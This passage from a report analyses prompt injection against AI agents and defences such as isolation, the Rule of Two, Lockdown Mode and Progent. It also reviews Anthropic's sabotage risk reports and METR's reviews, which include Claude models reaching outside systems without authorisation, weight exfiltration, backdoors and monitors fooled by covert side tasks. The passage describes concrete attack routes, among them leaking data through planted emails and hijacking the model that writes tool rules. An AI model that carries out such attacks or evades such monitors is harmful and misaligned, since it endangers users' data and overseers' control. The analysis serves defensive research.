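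In the second, an email from a colleague combined a permitted internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. One sentence from the user prevented most of these failures, so they were not the unavoidable kind that the proof describes.

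### Where the proof applies

The proof assumes that two indistinguishable states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not establish whether such a pair will always exist, since this depends on the deployment and on what the agent can verify. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents become more autonomous, but the theorem does not show this.

For many actions no such pair exists, because the action is wrong in every state. For example, no genuine email makes it right for Alice's first assistant to send her account number to a stranger. A rule against doing so has an attack success rate of zero, even if the assistant can still be hijacked in other ways, and it never refuses a legitimate request.

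Verification removes other pairs of cases that the agent can't tell apart. If Alice's clients sign their emails cryptographically, the agent can distinguish a client from a stranger impersonating one. The signature does not help if the client is lying or if somebody has taken over the client's account. The agent can check a claim that a department head approved something against company records, if the department head records approvals somewhere the attacker cannot write. Each method covers only some claims, and the attacker can make others.

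A model sometimes already has the evidence it needs to check a planted claim. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which planted comments said that some code had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models, perhaps because the models could read the code themselves.

Asking the user is the most general check. If Alice can always tell whether a client is really waiting, and answering costs her $5 of attention, then asking costs $5 per email whatever the attacker does. That is less than the cost of any policy in the example above, including confirming everything, which costs $18 when only 2% of requests are false. But Alice may not know whether the client is waiting, and someone who answers fifty such questions a day starts to approve them without reading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band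 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds that the attacker can then try to deceive the user instead of the model.

The proof also covers less than the word "hijacking" suggests. In the meeting example, the assistant is still trying to do what Alice wants and goes wrong because somebody lied to it. A loyal human assistant could make the same mistake. The attacker can only get the assistant to do what would have been proper if the lie were true, in this case confirm a meeting, whereas a hijacked model may do anything its tools allow.

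A future model could therefore be immune to inserted goals and still believe a false email. The proof supports the conclusion that an agent will sometimes act on false claims if it must act on claims it cannot check. This conclusion is narrower than saying that attackers can always hijack the model, which the proof does not establish, and it is likely to stay true for longer.

### Tasks in which a stranger's text must decide

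Several designs for secure agents keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that complete isolation also blocks true information. If the department head's approval can't affect the agent's decision, the agent will refuse a refund that the department head really did approve. The q = 0 policy then comes from the system's design rather than the model's choice.

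How much this matters depends on how often tasks need such information. *SPIDES* (2026), which tests defences for browser agents, classes 15 of its 56 tasks as data-dependent, meaning the right action depends on what the agent finds. Earlier benchmarks mostly lacked such tasks, so Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 open-ended ones in which third parties sometimes give instructions the agent should follow. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts these 60 by how much the user specifies. The user leaves the action open in 12, makes the action clear but omits some detail in 30, and specifies the task fully in only 18.

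People chose these tasks to test agents, so the proportions are weak evidence about ordinary work. But it's easy to think of real examples, such as following a program's setup instructions or rebooking a trip after the airline cancels a flight. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that complex tasks like these require an agent to revise its plan as it goes.

An isolation design can let a little information through, for example by having a second model read the email and return only a yes or no. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that even one bit can be enough to steer an agent onto a path the attacker prefers. With Alice's calendar assistant, the attacker only needs to control the answer to "is this a meeting request?" *SPIDES* measured this effect on a design that hides untrusted parts of a web page from the model in charge.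 The design blocked injected instructions, but attacks that only planted false data succeeded 43.3% to 63.3% of the time, depending on the model. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six such scenarios.

Seip and colleagues make some of these tasks possible again by checking values against an independent source. Suppose a user wants a software package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds a name in a forum post. A component that has not seen the name lists the acceptable answers, using only trusted sources such as the main model's own knowledge. Ordinary code then checks whether the name from the forum is on the list. An attacker can make the check fail, or choose between acceptable packages, but cannot get a malicious one accepted unless it was already on the list. With one model, this system completed 86.2% of the tasks on a benchmark, and no attack on the system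 succeeded. An earlier isolation design completed 18.5% of the tasks.

The method works only when there is a trusted source to check against. If Alice asks her assistant to pay a new supplier, and the account number appears only on a web page that an attacker may have altered, no trusted source can confirm the number. The genuine page and the altered page are the two states in the proof. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for defences outside the model, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

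Where no check is available, a company can still limit the loss. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps each customer's refunds. In the meeting example, suppose ordinary code let the assistant confirm only short video calls, reducing the cost of a false confirmation from $900 to $50. Confirming every request would then be the cheaper policy as long as fewer than two thirds of them were false.

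## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports: a case built on the model's own goals

In a series of reports published since October 2025, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because they have no dangerous goals of their own. A refund cap, by contrast, limits the loss whatever the model is trying to do. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's case is mainly a trustworthiness argument, supported by inability and control arguments. It is the most developed published argument of its kind, and outside reviewers have examined it claim by claim.

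### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on severe risks, Anthropic promises an "affirmative case" for any model above a certain level of capability. The case must identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them. Claude Opus 4 was below that level, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed it as practice in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it describes the risk as they saw it and does not claim to meet a target set in advance.

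Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot report covers threats that come largely from the model's own actions and excludes those in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". Prompt injection is an intentional harmful action by a human, so the argument does not cover it.

Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4:

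1. It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when prompted to.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions, although it might still misbehave in rare, isolated contexts.

Anthropic then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. For each, it estimated how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, its goals, Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and factors specific to the pathway. It concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

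The reassurance was strong for harms that need long, reliable and undetected work, but weaker for harms that a single action could cause. Anthropic was least able to rule out the model leaking confidential information to damage its developer, though this pathway was also the furthest from a direct catastrophe. The weaker reassurance matters for hijacking because the main danger for Alice's assistant is a single action that leaks information.

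### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has the same scope and reaches the same rating. It covers eight pathways. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, in general or on selected projects. It could plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of future models. It could copy its own weights out of the company, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in a major government. Leaks, a separate pathway in the pilot, no longer have their own entry.

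The argument now starts with the model's goals. Anthropic mainly wants to rule out dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that the model would pursue consistently across many ordinary interactions while trying to hide them.

The first claim is that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals. Earlier Claude models were widely used without showing warning signs, and Anthropic considers Opus 4.6 similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score the reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which the new model practised for rewards. It rated each from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to reshape the wider world, and none scored above 18. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to create misaligned models, and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce coherent or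 subtle misalignment. In one project they used heavy-handed methods to instil a hidden objective, and the model readily confessed to it until they trained it further not to.

The second claim is that Anthropic looked for dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and found no evidence of them. Its alignment assessment combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and tests by outside groups. The third claim is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this assessment. For this claim, Anthropic considers whether the model recognises tests, how faithfully its written reasoning reflects its real reasons, and how well it carries out sabotage when asked to.

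The fourth claim is that Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic argues that these limits make ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring and security controls are in place.

Anthropic does not think any of the first three claims is enough on its own. It also considers context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and neither pursues nor hides it elsewhere. Anthropic admits that its case against this is somewhat weaker, because it depends more on which scenarios the testers tried. It relies on the safeguards to address the remaining risk.

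### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed both reports with access to unredacted drafts and other evidence that Anthropic has not published. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low, and mostly agreed with the second and third claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appears in its written thoughts, where monitors would look for it.

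METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict on each of the four claims about Opus 4.6.

| Claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Mostly agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree |

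METR again agreed with the overall rating, but had two major disagreements about the evidence. The first was about the alignment assessment, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The second was that, in METR's view, Anthropic had little convincing evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence for an upper limit on its autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees.

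METR also thought that scale and training had changed too much since Opus 4.5 for that model's good behaviour to be strong evidence about Opus 4.6. It was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about goals the model has had since training, but weaker evidence about attackers, who may wait until companies connect the model to something worth stealing.

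### The August 2026 report

Anthropic expanded the argument during 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes between the abilities that covert misbehaviour would require, such as keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment and covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2".

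The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked through the new structure in a long commentary. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. It may be already known, unknown and pervasive, or unknown and limited to certain contexts. Each type contributes

P × H × U

to the total risk, where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Most of the eight claims argue that one of these factors is small for one of the types.

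Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

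The incidents involved no attacker, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that released versions have. Still, they show that a model with a narrow task and false beliefs about its surroundings can do real damage without a lasting goal of its own. An attacker who can write part of a model's input may be able to supply both the task and the false beliefs.

METR reviewed this report too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

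### Injection and outside attackers in the reports

In the pilot, Anthropic cites Opus 4's susceptibility to prompt injection as evidence that the model was not very capable. It argues that this weakness, along with susceptibility to a simple jailbreak and frequent errors, puts "a rough intuitive bound" on how complex a plan the model could carry out.

METR rejected this reasoning because, without evidence to the contrary, it considers vulnerability to prompt injection largely unrelated to capability. The objection seems right, since a model can be very good at a task and still follow instructions from the wrong person. An easily hijacked model might be worse at pursuing a secret plan of its own, because any document could distract it, but the same weakness makes it more useful to an attacker.

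The later reports do consider outsiders who tamper with training. Anthropic accepts that data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data, could substantially change a model's alignment, and says it cannot definitively rule this out. NDTV quotes its warning that backdoors produced this way would be "especially difficult to catch". In August, Anthropic addressed deliberately engineered misalignment in a separate claim and rated the risk low. All of this concerns attackers who change the model's weights, which an attacker who sends Alice an email does not do.

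Anthropic also assesses the risk from people who misuse its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February has four categories of catastrophic risk: sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. The weapons sections deal with jailbreaks and rely on filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and vetting of users with exemptions. None of the four categories is about an outsider taking over somebody else's agent. Anthropic reports on that in its system cards instead, for example by giving attack success rates for Opus 4.6. The omission makes sense because the risk reports cover catastrophes, not harms like a stolen account number.

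The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 addresses hijacking more directly. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. A model that always followed this rule would have principal loyalty. But the rule is a training target, and a hijacked model has failed to follow it. Attack success rates are the evidence of how often that happens, and claims about the model's goals cannot replace them.

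### The four claims when an attacker supplies the goal

Suppose that, in the August formula, P is 1% for one type of misalignment and safeguards fail to prevent 5% of the harm. These figures are invented, since Anthropic gives ratings in words. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.05 × H, or 0.0005 × H. If an attacker can always insert a goal, P becomes 1 in every session that includes the attacker's text, and the expected harm rises to 0.05 × H. To bring it back to 0.0005 × H with the same H, the safeguards would have to let through 0.05% of the harm instead of 5%.

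The claim about training gives no assurance against hijacking. A scan of the training environments can show that nothing in them rewarded power-seeking, but an attacker can hijack a model that never learned to seek power. The record of earlier models doesn't help much either. Millions of uneventful conversations are real evidence against a dangerous goal in the weights, because such a goal could have affected any of them. But conversations without an attacker's text are little evidence of how a model will behave when that text is present.

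Good character might still offer some protection. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to have traits such as honesty and concern for others, and a model with those traits may refuse to help with an obvious crime no matter who asks. The premise sets that possibility aside, but even without it the protection would be limited. Forwarding a file or confirming a meeting is harmless in most contexts, so a kind and honest model has no reason to refuse unless it notices that the request came from the wrong person.

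The alignment assessment can be correct and still not help, because it finished before the attacker wrote the email. In Anthropic's scheme, the closest match to hijacking is context-dependent misalignment, since a hijacked model has a dangerous goal in some sessions and not in others. Anthropic considers its own case weaker for this kind of misalignment. Because an attacker would search for a scenario that the testers missed, the residual risk that Anthropic leaves to its safeguards becomes the main risk.

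The third claim, that the model could not hide its goals from the assessment, has a similar problem, because a model that is hijacked later may have had no harmful goal to hide at the time. Some of the evidence for the claim is more useful, though. In SHADE-Arena, testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and it has to complete both without a monitor noticing. The harmful goal comes from outside the model, as it does in a hijacking, so the test measures how well a model can secretly pursue a goal someone else gave it.

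Opus 4 did badly on this test. With extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. By February, Anthropic had found in a targeted evaluation that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR learned privately that methodological problems had probably inflated the SHADE-Arena results, but it expected that further training could bring out higher scores. Of the evidence in these reports, this kind applies best to a hijacked model, and it was less reassuring for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.

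The fourth claim also partly holds, since hijacking a model doesn't give it new abilities. But an attacker can make up for some of the model's limits. If the model is poor at long-term planning, the attacker can make the plan and leave the model one short step. Some attacks need no plan, such as the single web request that leaks Alice's account number.

The limit on hidden reasoning also protects less than it seems to. It helps because a scheming model would have to write its scheme down, where a monitor could read it. But in the experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the most common successful attack was a fake message from the user. A model that believes such a message can reason openly about how to help its user, and a monitor looking for bad intentions would find none.

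Limits on capability also go out of date quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An argument about hijacking that depends on what a model can't do would need rechecking with each release.

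### A hijacked session compared with a lasting goal

Anthropic's argument explicitly addresses a different question, so it would be unfair to count all this as a failure. The danger it addresses is also worse than hijacking, because a model with a lasting goal could wait for months and act when thousands of copies are doing important work with little supervision. A hijacking normally ends with the session, so H is usually much smaller, which offsets some of the increase in P.

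How much smaller depends on the pathway. To degrade safety research across the board, an attacker would have to reach most of a very large number of sessions. Copying the weights out of Anthropic would probably take many steps past security controls, so the model's unreliability would help the defenders. A backdoor might need only one change to a program, made by a coding agent that had read a planted comment. A government official might make a bad decision after an agent read a document from an interested party and wrote a misleading summary. Neither of these last two examples requires the model to have had goals of its own before the session began.

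A hijacking can also spread beyond one session. An attacker can place the same text on a page that thousands of agents read, or have an agent save instructions in a memory that later sessions use. A hijacked agent with access to training data could poison it and put the attacker's goal into a future model's weights. Anthropic's original question about the model's own goals would then apply again.

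Developers who plan for hijacking still need evidence about the model's own goals. If an agent chooses all its actions before reading anything from strangers, an attacker's text can't affect those choices. But a model that learned a bad goal in training could still choose harmful actions.

### Which safeguards still work

Anthropic's safeguards are the part of its case that depends least on the model, but they vary in how well they would resist an attacker. Sandboxing, which runs an agent's code in a closed environment, restricts what the agent can reach regardless of its goal. In the August report, Anthropic lists sandboxing among its blocking interventions, along with weight security, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. The classifiers and any automated reviewers may themselves be vulnerable if they have to read the attacker's text.

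Much of the monitoring is asynchronous and examines records after the agent has acted. This suits a model with a lasting goal, because repeated misbehaviour gives the monitors many chances to catch it. In Mowshowitz's summary, one of Anthropic's arguments is that a model would have to think about sabotage so much that monitors would catch it at least once before it succeeded. In a hijacking, the attacker can do that thinking on their own computer, where the monitors can't see it. When a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, the monitors proved easy to fool unless they could also see the planning (METR, 2026).

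Checking afterwards can also be slow. One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after a first search had missed it. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Late discovery is still useful when somebody can undo the harm, such as by removing a backdoor that nobody has used yet. It doesn't help Alice get her account number back once it has leaked. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in August by arguing separately about reversible and irreversible threats.

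Most of these safeguards protect Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic claims that use outside the company is less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm, but that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm there. Alice's assistant runs outside Anthropic, so the company that sells it to her would have to restrict its tools.

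## Limiting the tools: Progent and the Rule of Two

A company that sells an email assistant can't stop attackers from writing to its customers, but it can choose which tools the assistant has. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who injects instructions can do anything they could do with direct access to those tools. Under that assumption, a developer can work out the worst case from a list of permissions, without predicting how the model will behave.

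The strictest version of that list follows the rule David C endorses, that a model reading a party's text should have no more privilege than that party. Alice would not let a stranger look up her account number or fetch web pages on her behalf, so her assistant should be unable to do either while it reads a stranger's email. But in the summary task, the assistant looks up the number before it opens the email, so taking away the lookup tool then still leaves the number in the text the model is working on. The developer has to either open the email in a fresh session that contains nothing private, or let the model keep the number and take away every tool that could send it anywhere. Strictly, the second option breaks the rule, because a stranger has no right to see the number.

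### Meta's Rule of Two

The looser rule in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) permits that second option. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

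If a task needs all three, the agent should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

The rule extends the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's third property also includes changing state, so the rule covers deleted files and unwanted payments too. Willison considers the rule the best practical advice while there are no reliable defences against injection.

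Meta allows any two of the properties because a serious attack needs all three. The attacker's text has to reach the model, and the hijacked model has to access something valuable and then send or change something. Alice's first assistant has all three properties, and its developer could remove any one of them.

Without A, the assistant would read emails only from people Alice trusts. It couldn't help with strangers' emails, and an attacker could still get in through a friend's hacked account or a forwarded message. Without B, it would open each email in a separate session with no access to her account or the rest of her inbox. A hijacked model could still fetch the attacker's page, but it could send only the attacker's own email there. Without C, it would keep access to her data and lose only the fetch tool, so this option is the best for her.

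The calendar assistant needs all three properties to do its job, so under the rule Alice has to approve each reply.

Some agents can change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet without access to anything private, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any attacker's text the agent has read is still in the session.

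Willison later criticised Meta's diagram of the rule, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. The rule partly addresses this because B also covers sensitive systems, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter, such as a test environment. This depends on the developer judging correctly which systems are sensitive. One of Meta's own examples of an agent without B is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites, and if hijacked it could fill them with spam.

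The combination of A and B has a different weakness. A hijacked assistant that can't send anything can still give Alice false information. Meta counts misinformation in the agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule does not address, but the consequences depend on what Alice does next. If the assistant puts the attacker's bank details in its summary of an invoice, she may make the payment herself.

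The Rule of Two applies only within a single session, which also leaves a gap if the agent has a memory. An assistant could read a hostile email in one session, save a note, and act on it the next day in a session that supposedly contains no untrusted content. To close this gap, the developer has to count saving the note as a change of state or treat the note itself as untrusted.

### Lockdown Mode

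OpenAI offers a version of the third option, which removes C. In February 2026, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for business, education and healthcare customers at high risk of attack. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the setting as a way to block the last stage of data theft. With it on, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. Agent mode and deep research are off, ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not show images in its answers. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to external services and changes made through connected apps when either conflicts with its protections.

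If Alice pasted the attacker's email into ChatGPT with this setting on, the model could not send her account number to the attacker by requesting a page from the attacker's server. The restriction on images also helps prevent a leak through an image that her screen loads from an address the model wrote. The email could still hijack the model and make it write a false summary, and OpenAI warns users about this.

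The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. In workspaces that an employer manages, administrators decide which apps stay connected. OpenAI advises them not to let even a trusted app change anything unless they are sure an attacker could not see the result. This advice is useful because an action that looks internal, such as editing a shared document, can expose data to anyone who can open the document. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting prevents leaks, since enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features may still let data out.

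### Progent: rules for each call

Lockdown Mode mostly turns whole features on or off. That is too coarse for a task that needs a dangerous tool for one harmless purpose, such as sending a single message to a known person. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether to allow each tool call. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments (the values passed to it, such as a recipient or an amount), and allows or forbids calls that meet them. A reference monitor checks every call against the current rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can carry on with the user's task.

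In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. A language model writes the first set of rules from this request alone, and allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the rule-writing model proposes allowing three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the monitor blocks the attempt to forward the inbox, and the agent still posts the summary.

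The difficulty is that the to-do list and the attack both arrive in emails, and both ask for more permissions. Progent handles this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Between one approved expansion and the next, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink or stay the same, whatever the attacker writes. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

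For Alice's summary, the rules would let the assistant look up her account number and read the email. The monitor would block the request to the attacker's server, and Alice could keep the fetch tool for other tasks. The blocked call would also be a useful warning. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early failures may reveal it.

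### What AgentDojo measures

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used to test most of the injection defences they broke. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It paired each task with every attacker goal for its setting, giving 629 test cases. The benchmark had more than 900 test cases by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

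In each case, the attacker's instructions appear where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated world to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money was transferred. A separate score records whether the agent completed the user's task.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence than Progent, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before reading any untrusted content and loses access to the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, this reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. They found that in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. If the model always obeys the attacker, 17% is the better estimate of the success rate, because the 7.5% figure counts cases in which GPT-4o had the necessary tools but did not complete the attack as failures.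 A real attacker could succeed more often by choosing a goal that suits the available tools.

With Progent, the attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. When they kept the first set of rules fixed, the rate was 2.5%. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, but this result assumes a security-conscious reviewer who would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

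These rates also depend on how often GPT-4o fell for the attacks. With fixed rules, the attack success rate was 2.5% instead of 39.9%, so about one in sixteen of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still succeeded. If the rules allowed the same share of the attacks that GPT-4o resisted, a model that always obeyed the attacker would carry out about 6% of all attacks. That is still well below 17%, because the rules check arguments as well as tool names.

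### The replication on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security firm LaunchSafe repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three settings, left out the travel setting because the model got stuck in long loops, and ran everything three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the rule-writer would permit it.

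| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The workspace results don't measure Progent's protection, because Qwen followed none of the injections there even without a defence. For banking and Slack alone, the mean attack success rate fell from about 39% to 6% with Progent, and to 4% under the adaptive attack.

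Narisetty and colleagues' test does not show that Progent resists adaptive attackers. They used a single handwritten attack template and suspect that its polite wording made the agent less likely to obey. They did not try the kind of automated search that broke the twelve defences, or an attack that uses only calls the rules already allow. LaunchSafe also builds its products on defences of this type, though the team is open about the limits of its test.

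With the defence, the agent completed two fifths fewer tasks under attack, and each task took about fifteen times as many calls to the model. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss with GPT-4o, so much of the loss may be because the model writing the rules was weak. But better models may not remove the problem on less predictable work. Li and Wen tested several defences on their open-ended tasks, again with GPT-4o, and found that the defended agents completed far fewer tasks than an undefended one. Attacks very rarely succeeded against most of the defences, because they blocked so much. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent was among the systems Li and Wen retested, and that some of the trouble came from assigning the wrong rules.

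### Harm through permitted calls

A monitor can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task requires. Shi and colleagues say this, and give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to prefer one product among several valid options. Their tests exclude two attacker goals of this type, which steer a travel agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They reasoned that someone who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and a human would be fooled too.

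That is a fair reason for not blaming Progent, but the user still gets the wrong hotel. In the original benchmark, two travel goals would account for 40 of the 629 cases. If all 40 attacks succeeded, Progent's overall attack success rate would be about 7% instead of 1%.

Payments are a more serious example. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Nobody knows the payee until the agent opens the file, so the first rules must allow payments to anyone or to no one. If they allow payments to anyone, the rule-writer can later restrict them to the payee named in the file, and the solver will accept this as a narrowing. But if an attacker has changed the payee in the file, the new rules allow payments only to the attacker. A narrowing can therefore remove the legitimate permissions and keep a harmful one, even though it adds none. Progent's rules can also cap the amount,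 which limits the loss without preventing it.

Rules that allow free text leave another gap. In the to-do list example, the Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any message, which is fairly safe when the recipient is the user. But if Alice asks her assistant to answer a client's question by email, the same kind of rule would let a hijacked model add her account number to the reply, and the client may be the attacker. A rule can close this gap if the whole reply is standard text, as it could be for the calendar assistant.

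Permissions can also build up over a long session. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until the user asks for something that uses the tool the attack needs. The first version of AgentDojo did not test this, so a low score on it is weak evidence about an assistant that handles a whole day's requests in one session.

### When the rule-writer is hijacked

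The second gap is that a language model writes Progent's rules. The model writes the first set from the user's request, before it or the agent has read any untrusted content, so an attacker can't influence those rules, although they may still be too loose. Later updates are more exposed to attack. The model decides whether an update is needed without seeing the result of the latest tool call, but it then has to read that result to write the new rules. If the result contains an attacker's text, that text may hijack the model writing the rules as well as the agent.

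If the system approves expansions automatically, a hijacked rule-writer can grant the agent any permission the attacker wants, and monotonic confinement gives no protection. The headline figure of 1.0% comes from this configuration, so it partly measures how well GPT-4o resisted the attacks while writing rules. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the rule-writer, which raised the success rate only marginally. This is encouraging, but the twelve broken defences had the same kind of evidence behind them before they were broken.

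If Progent refuses every expansion of the agent's permissions, a hijacked rule-writer can only remove permissions, which at worst makes the task fail. The first set of rules then limits everything the agent does. A safety case could rest on this configuration, provided that someone has checked those rules and that every tool call goes through the monitor. The second condition can fail when Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program between an existing agent and its external tools, because the proxy can't monitor tools built into the agent.

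Refusing every expansion also blocks the to-do list task, because the initial rules allow only a search for the email. A person could approve the three extra tools, but would have to decide whether an instruction in an email reflects what the user wanted. That is easy when the request is to send the whole inbox to an unknown address, but much harder when an attacker asks for a permission that the task could plausibly need.

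## Splitting the model in two: the dual-LLM design

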